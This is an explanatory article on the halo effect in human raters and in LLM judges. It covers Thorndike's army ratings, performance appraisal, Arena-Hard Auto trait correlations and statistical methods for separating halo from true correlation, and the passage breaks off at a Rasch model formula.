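# The halo effect in human ratings and in LLM judges

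## What the halo effect is and how LLM judges score text

The halo effect is the tendency for a rater's general impression of a person or text to influence how they rate separate traits. A teacher who likes an essay's style, for example, may also rate its facts as more accurate than they are. Psychologists have studied the effect in human raters for more than a century, mostly in the ratings that managers give employees and teachers give students. Large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) are now widely used to score essays, chatbot answers and the output of other models, often on several traits at once. Their scores on different traits, like those of human raters, are often highly correlated.

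Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested the halo effect in essay marking with 326 college students, many of them new classroom teachers. The researchers wrote two essays on economic globalisation and had each student mark one, first freely and then with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The first essay was polished but did not answer the question and cited no sources. Using the rubric, students still gave it an average of 8.65 out of 15 for citation and 18.15 out of 25 for answering the question. The second essay answered every part of the question and used proper sources, but contained twenty deliberate errors of spelling, grammar and structure. It averaged 9.29 for citation and 16.05 for answering the question, the latter lower than the first essay's score.

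The two essays differed in more than their spelling, so the errors may not explain the whole gap between their marks. The polished essay's citation mark is harder to explain without the halo effect. The question didn't explicitly ask for sources, which may account for some generosity, but the essay contained nothing that could earn citation points.

Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist who named the effect, described it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on different qualities agreed too closely. Thorndike wrote that raters tended to see a person as good or inferior in general and "to color the judgments of the qualities by this general feeling". The effect also works downwards, which some writers call the horn effect. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* says that a judge who likes someone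 rates that person high on every favourable ability, and a judge who dislikes someone rates that person low on all of them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, produced the downward form with a filmed interview in which a lecturer acted cold and distrustful. Most students who watched it found the lecturer's looks, mannerisms and accent irritating.

The halo effect has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, as Nisbett and Wilson describe it, the rater's overall impression fills in missing information or settles the meaning of an ambiguous trait. For example, we may assume a politician is honest because we like them, even though we know nothing about their honesty. Similarly, "impetuous" sounds charming in a warm person and dangerous in a hostile one. In the strong form, the impression changes the rating of something the rater has seen plainly and could have judged separately.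 The points for missing citations look like the strong form, since any rater could have counted the sources.

Research on essay marking often finds that one conspicuous trait, rather than a general impression, triggers the halo effect. *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks 200 trainee teachers gave to short stories by sixth-grade learners of English with expert ratings of the same stories. Spelling and vocabulary were the main triggers, and they swayed marks for other aspects of the writing. Whether the trigger is a single trait or a general impression, the mark for one trait partly reflects something else.

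### Halo, true correlation and observed correlation

Good traits often go together. Rezaei and Lovorn warn that their essays were an extreme case, because they deliberately gave the better-written essays worse content. In ordinary classes, students who write well usually know more about the subject too, so a teacher who gives better-written essays higher marks for content may be right.

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The true correlation between two traits is the one they actually have in the people or texts rated. The observed correlation is the one between their ratings, and it mixes true correlation, halo and noise. Halo is the part that comes from the rater rather than from the people or texts rated. Older papers call the true correlation "true halo" and call halo itself "illusory halo" or "halo error". The term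 "true halo" is confusing because it doesn't involve a mistake.

Suppose a manager rates thirty salespeople on product knowledge and on customer service, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.7. The true correlation may also be 0.7, because people who know the products serve customers better. Or it may be only 0.3, and the manager's liking for some of the salespeople raised the observed correlation. The ratings look the same in both cases. Careless or random marking can make halo even harder to detect, because it lowers the observed correlation.

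For this reason Nisbett and Wilson argue that correlations between ratings cannot even show that the halo effect exists. They add that a rater's separate tastes can also produce a correlation. A football player may like hearty people and find brawn handsome, while a drama student likes wit and finds lean, ascetic looks handsome. If hearty people tend to be brawny and witty people tend to be lean, both students' ratings of likability and looks will correlate, although neither judgment has influenced the other. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of twelve LLMs as essay graders, likewise does not treat raw correlations as evidence of halo, which it defines as the correlation among a rater's sub-scores that the real structure of ability does not explain.

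Halo is also different from severity, a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than a reference. A teacher who takes ten points off every trait of every essay is severe, but the correlations between the traits don't change. Halo makes a rater score one essay too high on every trait and another too low.

In *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) use "negative halo error" for cases in which raters make traits look less correlated than they truly are. The term does not refer to a bad impression that lowers every score, as the name might suggest.

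*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) reviews the traditional view of halo as a common and harmful rater error that inflates correlations, and concludes that every major element of that view is wrong or at least problematic. It proposes that applied researchers stop using halo measures as outcomes for the time being, partly because nobody had found a clean way to separate halo from true correlation. This is a serious objection to many older studies, but it mostly doesn't apply to experiments such as the one with the uncited essay, where the right answer is known in advance.

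### Performance appraisal and its separate ratings

Much of the research on halo grew out of performance appraisal, in which an employer evaluates an employee's work and gives feedback on it. *Performance Appraisal and Management* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), defines it more broadly to include setting expectations beforehand and rewarding performance afterwards. Employers use the results to decide pay and promotions and to tell employees how to improve, as EBSCO's reference article *Performance appraisal* explains. The methods range from a single overall rating to detailed scales for each important aspect of the job.

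An overall rating might be enough to decide who gets a bonus, but it would not tell a nurse whether to get training in record-keeping or in dealing with patients. Separate ratings can also have legal weight. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a federal employee's performance is rated against the standard for each "element" of the job, meaning each assignment or responsibility in the performance plan. According to the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's guide for supervisors, *Performance Elements* (2025), an employee who fails a critical element typically cannot get an overall rating above "Unacceptable". Poor work on a non-critical element alone cannot justify removal or demotion. So if a supervisor's liking for an employee raises the rating on a critical element the employee should have failed, the overall appraisal changes. If dislike lowers the rating on a critical element,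 the employee's job may be at risk.

Psychologists therefore treated halo as a fault that better rating methods should remove. *Procedures in employment psychology* already lists the absence of halo among its criteria for comparing rating methods, and comments that the average rater will not overcome the bias unless the scale helps. Later researchers kept working on the scales and also tried training the raters. Scales and rater training are two of the eight topics in *Performance appraisal and performance management* (2017), a review of a hundred years of this work.

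### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts. For example, Sunkavalli's audit mainly used 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The prompt, the written input to the model, contains an essay, the exam's official rubric, and an instruction to return the scores in a compact format that a program can read. The rubric has five competencies, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40. The model's response is limited to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for five numbers and hardly any reasoning.

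A program then extracts the numbers. If a model gave a score that was not on the scale, Sunkavalli's program changed it to the nearest permitted value, so 100 became 80. The models ran with some randomness, as they typically do in everyday use, so the same essay could get different scores on different runs. Each model therefore scored every essay at least three times.

Other researchers vary these steps. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had their LLM judges return an explanation with each verdict. They also shuffled the order of the permitted answers, since models can favour an option because of its position in the list. Many judges compare texts instead of scoring them. The prompt contains two answers to the same question, and the model picks the better one, overall or on a named trait. The halo effect can occur here too, if the model judges an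 answer more accurate because its tone is nicer.

An LLM judge's scores may be holistic or analytic. A holistic score is one overall rating, while analytic scores are separate ratings of several traits. In an example from Rezaei and Lovorn, an essay might get up to five points for creativity, four for reasoning and six for sentence structure. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for LLMs, adds a finer level called atomic, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question about the answer. Halo is a problem for analytic and atomic scores, but a single holistic score has no separate trait ratings to influence one another. People ask for analytic scores to learn things they couldn't learn from an overall score, and the more halo there is, the less they learn.

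An LLM judge can produce analytic scores by joint scoring, rating all traits in one response, or by separate scoring, rating each trait in its own call to the model. An LLM generates its response one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. In joint scoring, a grammar score can therefore affect the argument score that comes after it. Separate scoring prevents this, but the essay's fluent prose is still in the prompt, so a model that overrates the facts in well-written texts could still do so.

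Rao and Callison-Burch score criteria both separately and jointly. They treat separate scoring as the main method, partly because of the halo research on human raters that began with Thorndike. They call joint scoring "holistic", although the judge still returns a verdict for each criterion. Separate scoring takes one request per criterion instead of one for all of them, but they found that the cost rises much less than the number of requests. They also tested a newer kind of judge, the decision model, which returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. It takes all the criteria in one request, so anyone who switches to a decision model for its low price also gets joint scoring.

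### Graders, benchmarks and rewards

Teachers and education companies use LLM judges as graders. The halo effect makes the feedback misleading, because a student with clean prose and weak arguments is told that both are fine and doesn't work on the arguments.

Developers also use LLM judges in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In HealthBench, one of the seven benchmarks Rao and Callison-Burch drew on, an LLM judge checks chatbot replies against a list of criteria. Researchers usually validate such judges by their agreement with human labels. If the human labellers let style influence their accuracy scores, a judge that does the same will look more accurate than one that doesn't.

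The third use is in training, where a judge's score can serve as a reward, the number that the procedure pushes a model to raise. If the accuracy score partly reflects style, the procedure rewards the model for style and records it as accuracy. The score may come from a prompted LLM judge with a rubric or from a reward model, a model trained on human or AI judgments to score answers, usually for training another model. Chen and colleagues think scalar reward models, which give each answer one number, reduce a many-sided judgment to a coarse signal, and they see this as one reason developers have turned to rubrics.

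Human judgments also shape LLM judges. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further, in a stage called post-training. People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model could pick up any regular pattern in those judgments, including the halo effect.

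A high correlation between an LLM judge's scores for different traits therefore leaves three questions open. Do LLM judges show halo after accounting for the true correlation between the traits? Do the remedies that psychologists devised for human raters work on LLM judges? And does their halo come from the human labels in their training, or would it occur without those labels?

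## Correlations between trait ratings, from army officers to LLM judges

The oldest evidence for the halo effect comes from correlating the scores that raters give the same people on different traits. Thorndike did this with army ratings, and researchers now do it with the scores that LLM judges give texts.

### Rankings of American authors

The suspicion that an overall judgment might influence separate ones is older than Thorndike's paper. In *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*, Wells (1907) had twenty graders rank ten American authors, including Hawthorne, Poe and Emerson. Most of the graders were graduate students at a meeting of Columbia University's English Graduate Club. They ranked the authors for general merit, then for ten qualities such as charm, clearness, finish and euphony (a pleasing sound).

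Wells wanted to know which qualities readers judge authors by. If a grader ranked authors in nearly the same order for euphony as for general merit, Wells took euphony to be important to that grader. Wells measured the match by counting the pairs of authors that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Ten authors make 45 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would put about 22 or 23 of them in opposite orders. Euphony and finish matched general merit best, and clearness and wholesomeness matched it worst.

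Wells also saw that graders tended to let an author's overall rank influence the author's rank on a particular quality, so the result might be "a grading of Charm by general merit instead of general merit by Charm". Wells expected this mainly for qualities that graders understood only vaguely. Wells thought it probably did no serious harm, except to the grading of Proportion, and might have helped the grading of Finish.

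Some of the rankings support this optimism. The graders put Poe in the top two for general merit but last for wholesomeness. Hawthorne, the other author in the top two, had a median rank of 2.1 for imagination and 6.9 for wholesomeness. A very strong halo would have brought each author's ranks closer together, though a weaker one could still have affected vaguer qualities such as finish.

Wells then asked 24 graduates in psychology and education to rank the ten qualities by their importance to literature. Their order disagreed with the graders' actual standards on 28 of the 45 pairs, slightly worse than chance. The two qualities they considered least important, euphony and finish, matched general merit best. Readers may not know what they judge authors by, or the graders may have had no clear idea of euphony or finish and simply ranked the authors on them by general merit.

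### Correlations "too high and too even"

Thorndike first noticed the pattern in a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial companies. Estimates of the same worker's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were highly correlated, all to about the same degree. Thorndike concluded that the raters could not separate these traits from their general opinion of the worker.

The army ratings were a better test, because the army had tried to prevent this. It had officers rate physical qualities, intelligence, leadership, character and general value to the service, and told them to disregard all other qualities while rating each one. The ratings still correlated highly. In one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Thorndike also looked at eight raters who had judged both the cadets' general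 ability as officers and their skill at flying. The two ratings correlated .67 on average, although Thorndike thought about .40 was the most one could reasonably expect.

Thorndike argued that the correlations were "too high and too even". He judged them too high by comparing them with an estimate of the true correlation. Random noise in the ratings cannot explain why they were higher, since noise lowers correlations. If the true correlation between officer ability and flying skill were .40, and 60% of the variance in each set of ratings reflected real differences while the rest was random noise, the observed correlation would be .40 × √(.60 × .60), or .24. The correlations Thorndike found were far higher.

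Suppose each trait rating combines the rater's general impression with something specific to the trait, and the impression correlates with every rating at .76. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, any two ratings will correlate at .76 × .76, or about .58. These correlations are equal because the same impression affects every trait equally. Correlations between real abilities should vary more. One would expect a cadet's intelligence to have more to do with leadership than with physique, yet the correlations of rated intelligence with those two traits differed by only .07.

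Both halves of Thorndike's argument rest on assumptions about the cadets that he did not test. The .40 was an informed guess. A real general quality that helped cadets with everything would produce the same even correlations as a general impression in the rater's mind. Flying skill is also arguably part of being a good officer in an air service, so a rater could reasonably count it towards general ability, but the correlation between intelligence and physique is harder to defend this way.

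Later writers sometimes made the assumption stronger. *Procedures in employment psychology* repeats the cadet figures as examples of high correlations between "unrelated abilities", although Thorndike had allowed for a correlation of up to .40 between officer ability and flying skill.

### Five traits and a verdict on Arena-Hard Auto

The closest counterpart for LLM judges is *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), which ran the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto with four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. The benchmark has 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For each question, an LLM judge compares the tested model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model.

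Each judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each trait, it wrote a short justification and picked one of five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considered how much each trait should count for that question and gave an overall verdict on the same scale. A program turned the six choices into scores from 1 to 5. The judge made all six choices in one response, which is called joint scoring, although Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring some traits separately.

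Much like the army's rating scale, their prompt told the judge not to mix criteria. It gave the example that completeness is irrelevant to correctness. Even so, on average across the four judges, most pairs of traits had a rank correlation (which compares only the order of the scores) above .93. Feuer and colleagues call this "factor collapse", meaning that the five traits behave like one.

Some of the agreement may come from the rubric. Its definition of correctness includes following the user's instructions on style and formatting, which overlaps with the style trait. It also includes the advice that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A judge that followed the rubric would therefore give related scores for those traits.

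Feuer and colleagues introduce two measures for this kind of data. The first, schematic adherence, is a measure of how far the overall verdict follows from the trait scores. It uses a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the verdict:

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall score in judgment i, fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ are the five trait scores, the βs are the weights, and εᵢ is whatever the traits fail to predict. The fit is

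R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. If a judge always reached its verdict by averaging the five trait scores, R² would be 1. If it picked the verdict at random, R² would be close to 0. A second version of the regression adds squares and products of the trait scores, so that style could, for example, count for more when both answers are correct. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values.

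| Judge | R², weights only | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .703 | .738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .518 | .554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | .459 | .481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | .369–.376 | .394–.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | .260 | .292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | .068–.101 | .095–.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

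The extra terms add only two to four percentage points, so a more complicated way of combining the traits does not explain the verdicts either. For both models that were run with and without explicit reasoning, the verdicts followed the trait scores more closely with reasoning.

The second measure, psychometric validity, concerns whether the traits can be told apart. It is the average of three components. Cronbach's alpha is higher when scores for a trait are consistent across questions. The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables behind many scores. It is higher when each trait depends mainly on its own hidden variable. The last component is better when scores for different traits correlate less than scores for the same trait.

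Alpha is an awkward part of this index because it depends on the texts as well as the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, a version of alpha for yes-or-no scores was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones. If .52 were the judge's reliability, a perfect judge would have the same reliability. Zhu notes that Feuer and colleagues compare judges on one benchmark, which keeps the texts constant, but that alpha still need not rank the judges by accuracy. Repeating errors within a response can raise a judge's alpha.

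### Interchangeable traits and unexplained verdicts

The two main findings are difficult to reconcile. If a judge's five trait scores are almost identical, the verdict ought to be almost identical too, whatever weights the judge uses. If the verdict correlated with each trait at .93, as the traits do with one another, the five traits together would explain about 92% of the variance in the verdict. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, they explain about 10%. This is stranger still because the judge writes its verdict after the trait scores and has them in its context.

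The judge may score all five traits from a single impression and then base the verdict on something else. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) similarly attributes the unexplained part to factors outside the rubric. It reuses schematic adherence and treats √(1 − R²) as a measure of this "implicit bias", which would be about .51 for GPT-4o-mini and .95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B at its worst. But the unexplained part of a regression also contains random variation, and a judge that sometimes picks its verdict at random is unreliable without being biased towards anything.

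The two findings may also describe different kinds of scores. The regression uses individual judgments, but Feuer and colleagues don't state clearly whether the rank correlations do too or whether they compare the tested models' overall scores on each trait. This could greatly affect the size of the correlations. Suppose each trait score and the verdict are each the sum of the tested model's general quality, with a variance of 1, and random variation from question to question, with a variance of 4. Across individual judgments, any two of the scores correlate at 1/(1 + 4), or .20, and the five traits together explain only 11% of the variance in the verdict. Averaging over 500 questions shrinks the random variance from 4 to .008, and the correlation between any two traits rises to .99.

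This imaginary judge reproduces both findings without a halo effect. Its trait scores are poor measurements of a real difference in quality between the models.

Another result in the paper fits this explanation. Arena-Hard Auto can convert its verdicts into Elo ratings, which score each model on its wins and losses. After that conversion, the trait scores explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty by forcing the models into a consistent order. The conversion also pools hundreds of judgments per model, which removes random variation. A fairly close fit would not be surprising anyway, because some comparisons used five traits to predict the ratings of only about a dozen models.

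The prompt may have contributed too. Its instructions were to reconsider the weights for every question, so correctness might count most for a maths problem and style for a poem. The headline regression uses one set of weights for all questions, so it treats the effect of such changes as unexplained. Feuer and colleagues define a separate measure for weights that differ between groups of questions. However, this explanation would fail if the traits really were interchangeable within each judgment, because changing the weights would then make no difference.

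Finally, when the program could not extract a score from the judge's response, it recorded "no preference". This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's trait scores in the two settings without reasoning that both analyses cover, but for only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. A third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety scores were missing. Artificial ties would weaken the link between traits and verdict, though failures at these rates couldn't alone explain 90% of the variance.

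### Newer judges

These figures may not apply to current models, because all four judges are out of date and the better ones followed their trait scores more closely. Two 2026 studies examine newer judges' trait scores, but both concern student work and neither repeats the Arena-Hard Auto design.

Sunkavalli's essay audit included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. It measured the correlations that remained between a judge's trait scores after a statistical model removed the effects of overall quality and severity. When judges and trained human raters used the same rubric, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the human raters. Sunkavalli still calls the question open because a comparison across different rubrics had suggested the opposite.

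*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of grading in higher education, reports raw correlations that are closer to those on Arena-Hard Auto. Models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini families scored students' answers on coverage and accuracy, on justification and reasoning, and on terminology and clarity. The correlations between these scores ranged from .82 to .99.

The study also gives a variance inflation factor for each trait, which is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the trait's variance that the other traits predict. Qwen's score for coverage and accuracy had a factor of 44.6, so the other two scores predicted about 98% of its variance. Terminology and clarity was more distinct, but the other two scores still predicted 71% to 86% of its variance, depending on the model.

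A student who received three such scores would learn little more than from one. Coverage and accuracy alone correlated with instructors' grades at .78 to .80, which corresponds to 61% to 64% of the variance in grades. All three scores together also explained 61% to 64%.

Because the scores nearly duplicate each other, the regression weights are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score for terminology and clarity had a clearly positive correlation with the grades, but its regression weight was −0.12, as if clear writing lowered the grade. Once the regression included the other two scores, little independent variation remained in this one. For the same reason, it is hard to infer a judge's priorities from the weights in the Arena-Hard Auto regressions, although the total R² does not have this problem.

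The overlap may come from the choice of traits as much as from the judges. An essay can have good grammar and a poor argument, but an exam answer that leaves out half the material can hardly give a good justification. *Beyond Score Accuracy* concludes that the three scores largely capture one underlying construct. The traits may also largely go together in the students' answers themselves.

### Why a high correlation does not prove halo

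Thorndike, and later Feuer and colleagues, found that ratings of different traits correlated more strongly than they expected. Thorndike gave the correlation he expected for one pair of traits, so a critic could dispute that figure. Feuer and colleagues give no such figure, but treat the five traits as distinct because the rubric defines them separately. They describe the high correlations as the judges being unable to distinguish the traits.

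Even an accurate judge should produce high correlations for the tested models, because they differed widely in overall ability. One set ran from OPT-125m, a very small model released in 2022, to versions of GPT-4. A model that can barely write a coherent answer will lose to GPT-4 on correctness, completeness and style. The aviation cadets had already passed a selection process, so they presumably differed much less in overall ability, which probably made the true correlations between their traits lower. A correlation of .51 between cadets' ratings for intelligence and physique may therefore be stronger evidence of halo than one of .93 between chatbots' ratings for correctness and completeness.

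In Zhu's simulations, the yes-or-no version of alpha rose from .01 to .68 as the answers became more varied in quality, even though the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

The evenness of the correlations is less informative for the LLM judges too, because correlations above .93 have almost no room to differ from one another, whatever produced them. Safety ratings might be more revealing than the others, because a weak model's wrong answer to a maths question is usually as safe as a strong model's right one. If safety ratings followed the other ratings just as closely across such questions, real differences in quality would be a less convincing explanation for the correlations.

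The trait scores on Arena-Hard Auto are still little help to anyone who wants to know whether a model is better at correctness or at style, because they put the models in nearly the same order on both. Feuer and colleagues designed their second measure to describe a whole benchmark setting, including the questions and the tested models, so it serves that purpose whether the overlap comes from the judge or from the answers. But the claim that the judges cannot distinguish the traits depends on which it is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites the paper more cautiously, as evidence of effects "related" to the halo effect in human ratings.

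Human ratings present the same difficulty. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed decades of work on human raters and found that researchers disagreed about how to define several criteria of rating quality, and even more about which statistics should measure them. Thorndike had already acknowledged the central problem in 1920, writing that the halo seemed surprisingly large but that there were no objective criteria for determining its exact size. Researchers later used statistical methods to try to remove the true correlation from the ratings.

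## Separating halo from real correlation between traits

Halo, true correlation and noise all affect the observed correlation, and a simple formula makes it easier to see how they combine:

Rⱼ = Tⱼ + hG + eⱼ

Rⱼ is the rating of trait j, Tⱼ is the true level of that trait, G is the rater's general impression of the person or text, and eⱼ is random noise. The number h is the strength of the halo. At h = 0, the impression has no effect on the ratings. At h = .5, a rater whose impression of an essay is one standard deviation above average adds half a point to the rating of every trait, on a scale where the true levels have a standard deviation of 1.

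### A worked example

Suppose the true levels of two traits, such as grammar and argument, each have a variance of 1 and correlate at .30, and the rater's general impression is their sum, rescaled to a variance of 1. The impression is then perfectly accurate as an overall judgment of the essay, but the rater errs by letting it affect the separate ratings.

The sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × .30, or 2.60, so the impression correlates with each trait at 1.30/√2.60, or .806. Halo therefore adds 2 × .806 × h + h² to the covariance of the two ratings, and the same amount to the variance of each. The observed correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

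r = (.30 + 1.61h + h²) / (1 + 1.61h + h² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With h = .5 and no noise, this is 1.36/2.06, or .66, more than twice the true correlation. With h = .1 and a noise variance of 1, it is .47/2.17, or .22. The second rater also has a halo, but the observed correlation is below the true one, because noise lowers it by more than halo raises it.

| Halo (h) | Noise variance | Observed correlation (true correlation .30) |
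|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .30 |
| .5 | 0 | .66 |
| 0 | 1 | .15 |
| .1 | 1 | .22 |
| .23 | 1 | .30 |
| .5 | 1 | .44 |

Noise alone would have lowered the correlation to .15, so halo raised it to .22, but only someone who knew the amount of noise could tell. Halo is even harder to detect in the rater with h = .23, because that rater's observed correlation equals the true one even though the impression affects every rating.

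*Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three processes that psychologists distinguish: a general impression may affect the ratings of every trait, one conspicuous feature such as legible handwriting may dominate, or the rater may not properly distinguish what the traits mean. If the impression in the example came from grammar alone, h = .5 would give an observed correlation of .64 instead of .66, so the correlation is almost no help in identifying which process produced it.

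Lance, Lapointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, describe an earlier comparison of these three accounts, in which the general impression account explained the ratings best. The researchers behind that comparison also suspected that the kind of halo depends on the situation. That would fit the research on essay marking, where spelling and vocabulary often affect the marks for other qualities.

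### Videotaped performances and "negative halo"

Psychologists tried to establish the true correlation between traits, so they could compare it with the observed one, by having experts rate videotaped performances. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, experts rated taped job performances and agreed almost perfectly, with a median intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of .97. The study treated the average of their ratings as the "true scores" and used them to check the accuracy of ratings by 146 college students who watched the same tapes.

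Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, had people rate taped performances either immediately or after a delay. The true correlations between traits differed widely across sets of tapes, but they had only a small effect on the correlations between the ratings. Only extreme differences in the true correlation produced reliable differences in the ratings. Raters overestimated the correlation only when the true correlation was small.

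Several studies found that observed correlations between traits were lower than the true ones, which researchers called "negative halo error". One might conclude that halo disappears or even reverses when traits really do go together, but it would be odd if raters who exaggerate a weak link between two traits also overlooked a strong one.

The formula gives the same pattern without any change in halo. With h at .5 and the noise variance at 1, a true correlation of .10 produces an observed correlation of .36, which looks like halo, while a true correlation of .90 produces an observed correlation of .66, which looks like negative halo. The true correlations differ by .80 but the observed ones differ by only .29, so a small experiment could easily miss the difference.

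Lance and colleagues gave essentially this explanation in their 1990 paper on negative halo. They built a causal model of halo and used it to reanalyse data from Murphy and Reynolds and from a 1987 study by Kozlowski and Kirsch. Both reanalyses supported the hypothesis that negative halo can appear when raters have ordinary, positive halo but rate inaccurately. Lance and colleagues suggested that positive halo might be more widespread than researchers had recently thought.

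Videotape studies are especially prone to this problem. Averaging several experts' ratings removes most of the random noise from the true scores, while a single student's ratings keep all of theirs, so noise lowers the observed correlation more than the true one. A rater could still have real negative halo, for example a manager who exaggerates each employee's strengths and weaknesses to seem discerning, but an observed correlation below the true one isn't enough to show it.

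A later videotape study with 145 participants, *Under What Conditions Are Observed Intercorrelations Greater Or Smaller Than True Intercorrelations?*, tested another possible explanation, that raters who see the traits as more similar give them more similar scores. The participants rated both the performances and the similarity of the traits. The true correlation on the tapes explained a significant part of the variation in their rating correlations, but perceived similarity did not.

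The formula also assumes that h does not depend on the true correlation. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, tested this against rival theories in which halo grows or shrinks as the true correlation rises. They found no relationship, whether they analysed individual raters or groups.

These results depend on the experts' ratings being free of halo. An agreement of .97 shows that the experts gave nearly the same scores, but they would also agree if they shared a favourable impression of a performer. If their ratings contained halo, the "true" correlation would be too high and the students' halo would look too small. Eckes and Jin make the same caveat about expert ratings, and add that in many settings none are available. It's also unclear how well students judging strangers on tape represent managers who have worked with someone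 for years.

### Correlations within one rater and across raters

Another method needs two raters for each person but no true scores. Suppose supervisors A and B rate the same employees on initiative and job knowledge. If A likes some of the employees, this raises the correlation between A's ratings of initiative and A's ratings of knowledge, but it should not raise the correlation between A's ratings of initiative and B's ratings of knowledge.

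The second correlation is too low, however, because A and B don't agree perfectly even about the same trait. Suppose again that the true correlation is .30, h is .5 and there is no noise, but that each supervisor's impression is a personal liking unrelated to the employee's work. The correlation within one supervisor's ratings is (.30 + .25)/1.25, or .44. The correlation across supervisors is .30/1.25, or .24. The two supervisors' ratings of the same trait correlate at 1/1.25, or .80. Dividing .24 by .80 corrects for the disagreement and gives .30, the true correlation. Halo raised the correlation within one supervisor's ratings by 47%.

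Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, pooled 90 years of studies to separate halo from real overlap between traits. They concluded that when one person rated all the traits, halo inflated the correlations between them by 33% for supervisors and 63% for peers. These are relative increases, so a true correlation of .30 would rise to about .40 in a supervisor's ratings and .49 in a peer's.

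A general factor still accounted for 60% of the total variance after halo and three other sources of error were controlled for, which means that employees who are good at one part of the job do tend to be good at the others. An earlier article, *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000), describes how Viswesvaran had combined results from more than 300 studies on ten aspects of performance, including effort, leadership, job knowledge and compliance with rules. The aspects shared over half of their variance, and the article attributes much of this to real performance instead of halo. It suggests that intelligence and conscientiousness are likely common causes because both help with many parts of a job.

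These results are a reason not to treat every high correlation between performance ratings as a mistake. Separate ratings may still be useful, because Viswesvaran and Ones point out that what is specific to each aspect of performance may matter for some purposes, such as designing training.

The method assumes that the two raters' impressions are independent. In the original worked example they were not, because the impression was the sum of the two true traits, so any two raters who formed it accurately would have the same impression. The correlation across those raters, after the correction for disagreement, would be .66, and a researcher using the method would treat all of it as true correlation. Two supervisors may share an impression because both have heard about an employee's reputation. Two LLM judges may share one because both respond to fluent prose, so checking one model's scores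 against another's would miss that part of the halo.

The correction also treats disagreement between raters as error. Viswesvaran and Ones strongly defend this, arguing that without consistent measurement there would be no basis for selecting employees, evaluating training or awarding merit pay. They reject the view of some researchers that performance is partly a social construction and that disagreements between raters are not errors. But if supervisor A sees an employee on good days and supervisor B sees the same employee on bad days, both may accurately describe what they saw, and A's high ratings across the board are not entirely halo.

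Eckes and Jin describe a related design in which a different rater scores each trait, so no rater has an earlier score to be consistent with. Lai and colleagues found less halo with this design. However, it costs more, and raters who respond to the same conspicuous features can still produce a shared halo.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A many-facet Rasch model uses all the ratings at once. It estimates the quality of each text, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each trait (how hard it is to score well on it) on one scale. For text n, rater j, trait i and score k, the usual form is

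log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − αⱼ − δᵢ − τₖ

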